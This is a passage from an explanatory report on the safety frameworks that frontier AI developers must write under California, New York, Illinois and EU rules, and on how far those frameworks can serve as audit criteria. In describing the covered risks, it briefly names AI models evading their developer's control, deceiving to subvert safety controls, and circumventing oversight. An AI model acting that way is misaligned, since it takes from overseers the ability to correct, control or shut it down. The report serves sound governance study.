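# Legally required contents of AI developers' own safety frameworks, and their use as audit criteria

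## How developers' own safety frameworks became a legal requirement

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. Since then, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to write their own. Developers also commit to writing one under the first commitment in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models. The state laws call the document a "frontier AI framework", and the EU code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework".

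The core of a framework is a series of steps from a test to a decision. For example, a developer may worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer first runs a capability test, such as comparing how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. It then compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance in the framework. If the model has reached the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards such as training the model to refuse such requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, and guarding the model's weights (the numerical parameters a thief would need to copy it). Senior staff then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough and decide whether to release the model.

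The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists much the same parts as typical of these frameworks: risk identification, thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and governance. It also notes that developers agree more on this outline than on how to carry it out.

### From voluntary policies to law

The AI company Anthropic announced one of the earliest frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own account of such policies that month. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a commitment, which no regulator enforced, to develop and publish frameworks.

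California's first attempt at a statute, SB 1047, would have required much more than documentation. According to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the bill called for a full shutdown capability, safety protocols in place before training began, and yearly audits by independent assessors, with penalties that rose with the cost of the computing power used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, finding it too burdensome for developers, according to *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Kumayama, Levi and colleagues, 2025). Newsom then convened a working group of academic and policy experts. Its final report, of 17 June 2025, recommended an approach of "trust, but verify" without endorsing any particular bill.

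On 9 July, Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, describes the new duties as codifying commitments that leading developers had already made.

Legislators cut the bill further before it passed. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a Californian news organisation's record of the bill, include two cuts that directly affect auditing. An earlier draft required a protocol that described the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final text requires a description of how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects. The draft also required a yearly audit, from 2030, of whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer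 Protection Committee wanted the audits to start late so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow. Legislators then removed the audit altogether, and Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025.

The European Union arrived at a similar document less directly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The framework comes from Article 56, on codes of practice, since Article 55 does not require providers to write one. In the text the European Union (2024) adopted, the AI Office (the European Commission body that supervises these providers) and a board of member states' representatives assess whether a code covers the Act's obligations.

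Independent experts drafted the resulting General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which was published on 10 July 2025. The first commitment of its Safety and Security chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Strictly speaking, EU law requires providers to manage the risk, and the written framework is part of the Commission-endorsed way to prove compliance.

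New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating changes that took until spring to pass. The bill the legislature first approved would have prohibited deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. On 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed an amendment that repealed and replaced that version. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, drops the prohibition and follows California's definitions and list of subjects almost word for word.

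Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Act also copies California's list, and it restores the annual independent audit that California had cut. A developer may follow designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits that are at least as strict, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

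### Who must have a framework

In the three states, only a "large frontier developer" must have a framework. This is the developer of a "frontier model" whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train a model above the computing threshold and have to publish only a basic transparency report, a short document with details such as the model's release date and intended uses.

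The EU rule applies more widely. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as carrying systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The rule has no revenue test. It applies to providers established outside the EU if they place models on the EU market, according to the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies that fine-tune someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

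The starting dates differ too. In Illinois, some duties begin in 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028. In the EU, the rules applied to new models a year before the Commission could enforce them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

| Jurisdiction | Rules on frameworks apply from | Computing power used in training | Revenue test |
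|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
| Illinois (SB 315) | 1 January 2028 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
| EU (AI Act and Code) | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None |

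### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A framework under the state laws has to deal with "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. The enacted text of SB 53, which a public archive of AI legislation reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), starts from a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute materially to harm on a certain scale. The harm must reach one of two levels: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

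- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet the definition's requirements for both scale and cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as alternatives, which would make the definition far broader. A risk that a model slips out of its developer's control and does only minor damage falls outside the definition. As worded, the definition also excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs with a model's help, unless the model is also doing something else on the list.

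SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from its definition. The first is risk from information in a model's output, if anyone could find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. The third is harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition and exclusions.

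The EU's "systemic risk" covers large-scale negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of casualties and no closed list of causes. A developer that writes one framework for both the EU and California therefore has more to cover under EU law than under California law.

### What an audit would measure

An audit checks what an organisation has done against set criteria. It needs an auditor, an audited party, criteria, evidence and a conclusion, and the Illinois law specifies all five. The auditor is a third party with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer. The audited party is the large frontier developer, and the criteria are the requirements in the Act's section on frameworks. The auditor receives as evidence the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions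 of published documents. The conclusion is a signed report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", with a description of any material deviations.

What an auditor can conclude depends on the audit criteria. Suppose a framework commits its developer to run a biological-weapons test before every release and to hold back any model that scores above 80%. If the auditor finds the test logs, a score of 74% and a signed approval, it can report that the developer did what it had promised. The auditor cannot tell from the logs whether a model that scores 74% is safe to release, or whether the test measures dangerous ability at all.

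A compliance audit checks whether the developer did what the law and its own framework require. An adequacy assessment judges whether following the framework would keep risk acceptably low. A developer can pass either one and fail the other. It might faithfully follow a lax framework, or fall slightly short of a very demanding one and still run less risk than its competitors.

Illinois requires "an independent audit of compliance". All three state laws use the word "adequacy", but in the list of things a developer must write about, where it refers to the developer's review of its own mitigations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's commentary, describes the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes are "actually operating as intended". That is a real change, though the company still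 largely decides what its processes are intended to do.

The legislature and the developer each write part of the audit criteria. The legislature lists the subjects that every framework must address, such as thresholds, mitigations and the use of outside assessors, and the developer decides what its framework says about each one. Because the statutes require the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, what the developer writes in it becomes binding. An auditor in Illinois would have to check both that the framework covers the listed subjects and that the developer followed what it wrote.

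METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft written in the voice of a hypothetical developer. METR drew its contents mainly from the Code and secondarily from existing company policies and SB 53. The draft has headings for post-market monitoring, independent external assessors and the allocation of responsibility. Another developer could keep every heading and make quite different commitments under them.

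The rules differ in how much they constrain developers' frameworks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote that the July 2025 version of SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Later amendments changed the list of subjects but still prescribed no particular standards. New York's wording is slightly firmer because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, but the developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. The EU Code specifies considerably more of the content, but still relies on each signatory to define the levels of risk it will accept.

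Outside testing is one example of how this affects an audit. Suppose one developer promises to give independent experts four weeks with every new model before release, while another promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate". Both have described their approach to using third parties. If the first developer cuts the four weeks to three, its auditor has a deviation to consider, whereas the second developer's auditor may have nothing to report even if that developer consults nobody.

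In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature called voluntary frameworks an industry best practice, but judged that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, and declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The Act sets the subjects a framework must cover but lets each developer decide what to commit to. It also requires developers to publish their frameworks and sets penalties for breaking them. Are these requirements enough to make a framework that a developer writes, and may later rewrite, a good standard for auditing that developer?

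## What California and other US states require a framework to contain

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025). SB 53 defines the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

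### The ten subjects

The minimum answers in this table are inferences from the statute's wording, and a court or the state's attorney general could insist on more.

| Subject | What the developer must describe | Least that could satisfy the words | What an auditor could then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | How it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | A sentence naming the standards and practices the developer drew on | Whether the framework contains the borrowed material |
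| 2. Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to spot capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Who sets the thresholds and when staff test models against them, without the thresholds themselves | Whether those people set thresholds and ran tests |
| 3. Mitigations | How it applies safeguards on the basis of the test results | A statement that a safety team chooses safeguards to suit the results | Records of the team's choices |
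| 4. Deployment decisions | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | A named official who reviews the evidence before release | A dated approval and the papers behind it |
| 5. Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and the effectiveness of safeguards | A statement that the developer consults outside experts when it sees a need | Contracts and reports, if there are any |
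| 6. Updates | How it revisits the framework, any criteria that trigger an update, and how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report | A yearly review, and a case-by-case judgement about changed models | Whether the review and the judgements took place |
| 7. Cybersecurity | Its practices for protecting unreleased model weights from tampering or theft by insiders and outsiders | A short list of common controls, such as restricted access and logging | Whether the controls exist and work |
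| 8. Critical safety incidents | How it identifies and responds to them | A reporting channel and a team that handles reports | The incident log and the team's records |
| 9. Governance | The internal practices that ensure staff carry out all these processes | An executive with responsibility for the framework | The executive's appointment, powers and reports |
| 10. Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including a model's circumventing oversight | A statement that staff test and monitor models used in-house | Test records and monitoring logs |

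Thresholds matter most to an auditor, because the choice of safeguards and the decision to release both depend on them. Read literally, the statute requires a developer to explain its process for defining thresholds, which it could do without stating one. For example, a framework might contain this sentence: "Our safety team sets capability thresholds with advice from outside specialists and tests each new model against them." An auditor could confirm that the team exists, took advice and ran tests, but could confirm that a given model stayed below the threshold for biological weapons only if the team had recorded a threshold precise enough to compare with a test result.

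Other requirements in SB 53 leave similar gaps. A framework must include "any criteria that trigger updates", so a developer with no such criteria has nothing to describe. A developer must review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law does not define "extensively". An auditor who finds 200 employees using an unreviewed model would need the developer's own definition to know whether it had broken this requirement.

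The section on incidents needs to cover only what SB 53 calls a critical safety incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the four kinds in its analysis of 11 September 2025:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
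- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The July version of the bill counted any unauthorised access to weights as an incident. Under the enacted definition, a developer could omit from its incident procedures any theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone, but it would still have to describe how it tries to prevent such thefts.

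Several of the subjects also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers only "foreseeable and material" risks, wording that New York also uses. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argued that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly deem immaterial or unforeseeable. A developer therefore decides which risks to cover before it describes any threshold.

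### What "describes how" and "approaches" require

SB 53 sets no capability threshold or level of acceptable risk, requires no particular safeguard, and contains no rule that stops a release. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a nerve agent, the developer must have a process for reviewing that result when deciding whether to deploy the model, but the Act does not require the developer to withhold the model. According to the committee, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

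New York's legislature adopted the same approach and acknowledged in the findings of its amending bill that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (New York State Senate, 2026).

Under these laws, a developer's own promise can still bar it from releasing a model. The laws require a developer to "comply with" its framework, so if the framework states that the developer will not deploy a model above a certain threshold without specified safeguards, that commitment becomes a legal duty, and the developer risks a civil penalty if it deploys the model anyway. If the framework states only that the developer will consider test results, the developer is only required to consider them.

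"Implement" and "comply with" also cover different failures. A developer that never sets up the review committee its framework describes has failed to implement it, while one that sets up the committee but releases a model without consulting it has failed to comply. An auditor could look for the first failure in organisation charts and budgets, and for the second in the records of individual releases.

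A developer that uses no outside assessors might satisfy the law by saying so, but this is arguable. The committee's description of the bill supports that reading, since it said developers must explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. The enacted text, however, requires a developer to describe how it approaches each subject, not whether it does anything about it, and describing how one approaches "using third parties" seems to presuppose some use of them.

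There is probably a lower limit, though. A page of assurances that the company takes safety seriously contains no "technical and organizational protocols" and does not describe how the company does anything. An attorney general could use both points against a very thin framework, but they would help much less against one that accurately describes a real but undemanding process.

This wording gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because the Act penalises a developer for breaking a precise promise but does not say how precise a promise must be.

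### How the wording changed during 2025

The July 2025 version of SB 53 called the document a "safety and security protocol" and required developers to describe its contents "in specific detail". On 16 July, the Assembly committee analysed that version and set out amendments Wiener had agreed to, which mainly added thresholds. The committee reasoned that outside experts could verify a developer's reports by testing its models against its published thresholds.

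| Subject | July 2025 version, with the committee's amendments | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The thresholds themselves, how the developer will tell whether a model has reached them, and what it will do at each one | How it approaches defining and assessing thresholds |
| Testing | The procedures it uses to test for catastrophic risks, including misuse, malfunction and loss of control | No separate subject |
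| Mitigations | The mitigations, and how it assesses whether they work | How it approaches applying mitigations based on test results |
| Reproducibility | How far outside bodies could reproduce its assessments | No equivalent |
| Incidents | The steps it would take, whom it would notify and when, and whether it could promptly shut down models it controls | How it approaches identifying and responding to incidents |
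| Internal use | Its testing procedures, and a reporting schedule specified in days | How it approaches assessing and managing the risk |
| Standards, deployment reviews and governance | No equivalent | Three new subjects |

The enacted list adds some subjects but requires less about most of the old ones. A protocol that followed the July version would have given an auditor a threshold, a test and a promised response to compare with the developer's records. Under the enacted wording, a framework contains all three only if the developer chooses to include them.

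Some changes between July and September tightened the bill. The July version let a developer exclude models that it judged not to pose material catastrophic risks, provided it explained how it did so. The enacted law has no such exception, so the framework has to apply to the developer's frontier models. The July text also required developers to "write, implement" and publish their protocols. Legislators later added "comply with", which made a developer's promises more explicitly binding, although they also reduced what it had to promise.

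The committee's September analysis lists the simpler disclosure requirements, which dropped "specific detail", among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". At the hearing on 11 September, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told members that the safety disclosures had been "streamlined and simplified". Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither gave a separate reason for dropping the phrase.

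The most likely reason is confidentiality. In a letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that they appreciated the change in "the level of detail required" of the framework, though they still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The remark appears in the part of the letter about trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Governor Newsom's position may also have mattered, since he had vetoed Wiener's previous bill.

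The public had little time to scrutinize the new wording. The committee worked from a text amended on 5 September and noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. It approved the bill by 12 votes to 1 on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day and the Senate agreed to the changes on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Under either version of the bill, developers would have decided what their safety protocols contained. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told members in July that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The summer's amendments changed how precisely developers had to document their choices.

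### New York and Illinois

New York's list of ten items, in New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is the same as California's except for cross-references and a hyphen. The important difference is in New York's introductory sentence, which requires a framework that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" each subject. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows that this version of the section was still current on 24 October 2026.

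New York demands more on paper. A developer could describe its approach to thresholds in general terms, but it would struggle to explain in detail how it handles defining them without giving at least one example. The word "handles" also suggests what the developer actually does. Unlike California's July version, however, the New York text does not expressly require the framework to include the thresholds themselves.

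Lawyers who advise developers are not sure the wording will change anything. While the amendment was still before the legislature, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper told Cybersecurity Law Report that a framework "may not look any different if those two words were not there". In the same article, Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn advised companies to watch what level of disclosure regulators accept.

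That advice matters more in New York, because a regulator there can write rules. The New York State Senate's text of the amending bill authorises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations that implement the Act. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including one that developers send it their frameworks. A regulation could in principle spell out what "in detail" means for each subject. Borgia called the department "one of the most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators in the country", so such a regulation is a realistic possibility.

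California's SB 53 gives no agency a general power to specify what a framework must contain. It does direct the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers the Act covers.

Illinois returned to California's wording. Section 10(a) of the enrolled Act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" the same ten subjects, without New York's "in detail" and again with only trivial changes to the entries. The section opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028".

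New York and Illinois define "deploy" slightly differently, which affects when the review before deployment applies. In New York, giving a third party access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. Illinois also excludes access mainly for research, so under its law a developer could give a model to outside researchers without triggering the deployment review that its framework describes.

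Illinois, the only one of the three states that requires an audit, has thus chosen the looser of the two wordings. This may matter less in practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. A company that publishes a single framework for all three states has to meet New York's wording, so its auditor in Illinois would receive the more detailed document. A company could instead publish a separate, less detailed framework for Illinois, though it would have to explain the difference to anyone who compared the two.

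### The argument over leaving the substance to developers

Defenders of an open-ended list usually argue that the science changes too fast for a statute. In his message vetoing SB 1047, which the committee quoted at length, Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy" and argued that regulation has to keep pace with it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross its high-risk threshold soon, according to the committee's July analysis. If a legislature had written a particular biology test into law that spring, every leading model could have passed it within a year.

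Uncertainty about the evidence supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. The committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma". Measures adopted on limited evidence may turn out to be useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared. Requiring developers to describe their methods produces some evidence in the meantime, though how much depends on what they write.

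Defenders of the list also point to developers' expertise. Newsom's working group, in a passage the committee quoted, observed that AI companies hold "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". Anthropic supported the bill partly because it relied on disclosure rather than "prescriptive technical mandates". The company added that without such a law, competition might push developers of increasingly powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

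In another passage, however, quoted in the July analysis, the working group described developers alone as "simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology" and especially its risks. Together, the two passages are a good argument for making developers share what they know, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much to write down.

The argument against the open list is that a developer can satisfy it with generalities, leaving readers unable to compare companies. The committee had found this problem in model cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, which vary so widely in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others. Frameworks written to an open list can mislead in the same way. Critics can object that a company's exact thresholds are too high, but they have little to examine when it publishes only a process for choosing thresholds.

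Fast-changing science is a good reason to keep numbers out of a statute, but it does not justify letting a developer leave its own numbers out of its framework. The July version of SB 53 would have let each developer choose its thresholds, provided that it wrote them down, and change them as the science changed, provided that it published its reasons.

Keeping security details secret is a better reason for the enacted wording. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them, and a precise description of a dangerous-capability test could show an attacker what the model can do. The trade groups cited the working group's own advice that developers should disclose specific vulnerabilities with care. But the July version already allowed developers to redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, as the enacted law does. The trade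 groups replied that making companies justify redactions was "less effective" than not requiring the sensitive information at all.

A developer that redacts a threshold from the published copy of its framework must still follow that threshold, and an Illinois auditor can read the unredacted text. But if the developer never writes the threshold into the framework, the auditor has no promised limit to compare with the model's test results.

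## What the EU Code of Practice requires a framework to contain

A developer that signs the EU Code must write its risk levels into its framework and justify them, neither of which SB 53 requires. It also commits not to proceed with a model unless it has found the model's risks acceptable. An auditor could do much more with this framework than with one that only meets California's minimum, although the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

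### The Code's legal status

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act are mandatory. The Commission and the board of member states have confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with those duties. However, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states in its opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore find that a company followed the Code and still broke the Act.

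Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity" only to providers that comply with a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that Europe's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Code is a stopgap until such a standard exists. However, the legal papers *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) both state that following the Code gives a provider this presumption, which would leave the Commission to prove a breach.

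Signing mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. In its FAQ, the European Commission says it will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Companies that have not signed must report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. The Code is therefore a reference point even for companies that reject it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and expects providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters in another way.

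A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version. The Act may also provide a way to bind companies that don't sign. Article 56, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Act does not define that term. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an analysis of the early drafts, argues that general validity could make a code enforceable against every provider, but accepts that a narrower reading is defensible.

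In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only this chapter. The chapter probably applies to fewer companies than that. Companies may sign it even if they have no model it covers, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that the systemic-risk duties would cover only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

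Meta is the most prominent company to have declined. It argued that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the September list either.

### What the document must cover

Measure 1.1 of the Code sets out the contents of a framework. The signatory must give a "high-level description" of its processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, including processes it has planned but not yet introduced. It must also cover seven more specific subjects:

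- **Trigger points:** when it will run extra, lighter evaluations of a model, and why it chose those points.
- **Acceptance criteria:** how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers, with a justification.
- **Safeguards:** what safety and security measures it would need once a model reaches each tier, in outline.
- **Forecasts:** when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.
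- **Outside input:** whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed with a model and, if so, by what process.
- **Responsibility:** who in the company is responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- **Updating:** how it will revise the framework and approve the new version.

The trigger points apply between full assessments, which a signatory must carry out before release and after certain later changes. The signatory can define these points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access to the model. For example, it might promise in its framework to run an automated biology test each time the computing power used to train a model doubles. An auditor could then compare the training logs with the test dates.

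The Code requires a less precise description of safeguards. A framework could state that its second biology tier calls for "enhanced access controls" without explaining whether that means checking users' identities or blocking certain questions. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, includes a main recommendation that developers map capability thresholds to named responses. An auditor could more easily check a named response, such as verifying the identity of every user who asks for help with virology.

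A signatory may forecast when it will reach its next risk tier as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on estimates it produced with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching its next cyber tier within nine months at 70%. If it has done nothing six months later to prepare that tier's safeguards, an auditor has a good reason to ask why. A wrong forecast is not in itself a breach. California has no equivalent of these forecasts.

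A signatory must state "whether and, if so, by what process" people outside the company influence its decisions, so it may answer that nobody does. It is arguable whether California's equivalent requirement on third parties allows the same answer. Under a separate requirement of the Code, signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a model before release.

A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy and presents the evidence about the model in a separate Model Report.

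### The risks a framework must address

Every signatory has to address four "specified" systemic risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
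- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

A signatory may conclude that one of these risks is very low for its model, but it must still set tiers for that risk and assess the model against them. SB 53, by contrast, leaves room for a developer to omit risks it considers immaterial.

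The Code's four risks also cover more than California's list of causes. Cyber offence, for example, includes attacks that a human hacker closely directs. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the state laws.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks from the broad areas that the AI Act covers, drawing on examples such as major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. They then decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

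This second stage gives companies considerable room for judgement. A developer might drop discrimination from the assessment, reasoning that it is not "specific" to advanced capabilities because much weaker models also produce discriminatory text. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the four specified risks as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to other risks, and notes that the list barely mentions fundamental rights except under harmful manipulation. Most risks to privacy and equality therefore appear in a framework only if the signatory judges them to be systemic.

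### How a signatory decides whether to proceed

Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk it has identified, the signatory defines a series of systemic risk tiers. It must base them on the model's capabilities, and may also use the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. If tiers do not suit a risk, the signatory may use another kind of criterion, except for the four specified risks.

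Suppose a company tests how often novices can correctly plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with a model's help. Its three biology tiers begin at success rates of 30%, 60% and 90%. Its new model scores 54%, so the model has reached the first tier and two higher tiers remain. If the model had scored 95%, the company would have had to define a higher tier. This rule prevents a developer from relying on a framework whose highest threshold its model has already passed.

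The company cannot use the raw score, because Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model will become more capable after the test, that the test underestimated it, and that people will find ways around the safeguards. If the company's framework adds ten points to every score, 54% becomes 64%, and the company has to treat the model as second-tier. Another company with identical tiers might add only two points and apply first-tier safeguards to the same model. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure, so an auditor would have to examine the margin as closely as the tiers.

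The signatory must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this method ensures that both are acceptable. These reasons give someone assessing adequacy much more to examine than a bare threshold would. For example, if the company justifies its 60% tier by saying that trained biologists succeed at about that rate, an outside expert can check the figure and question whether a trained biologist's success rate is a sensible threshold.

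The Code's glossary does not define "measurable", and the word does not necessarily mean numerical. If a framework defines a tier as "meaningful help to a novice", the developer could say this is measurable because it can run an experiment with novices. But unless the framework also states how large an effect counts as meaningful, nobody can tell from the results whether the model has reached the tier. The AI Office would have a good argument for requiring such a threshold, because the Code's introductory recitals call for interpreting the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

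Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it must take measures to make them acceptable before proceeding. These include improving its safeguards, repeating the assessment and, where necessary, withholding the model, restricting access to it or recalling it.

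In the biology example, the second-tier safeguards might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests. If testers easily get around the refusals, the company cannot release the model until it has fixed them or reduced the risk to an acceptable level another way. SB 53 has no such rule. Measure 4.2 also applies to a company's own use of its models, so a signatory could not keep using an unacceptably risky model internally while it worked on a safer version for the public.

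Under the Code, signatories decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable, and a company racing its competitors has a strong incentive to decide that they are. An auditor could check who made the decision, on what evidence, and whether it came before the release. A company would plainly break the Code by releasing a model that its own assessment had found unacceptable, but if the assessment was favourable and weak, an auditor would have to judge the assessment itself.

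### Security and governance

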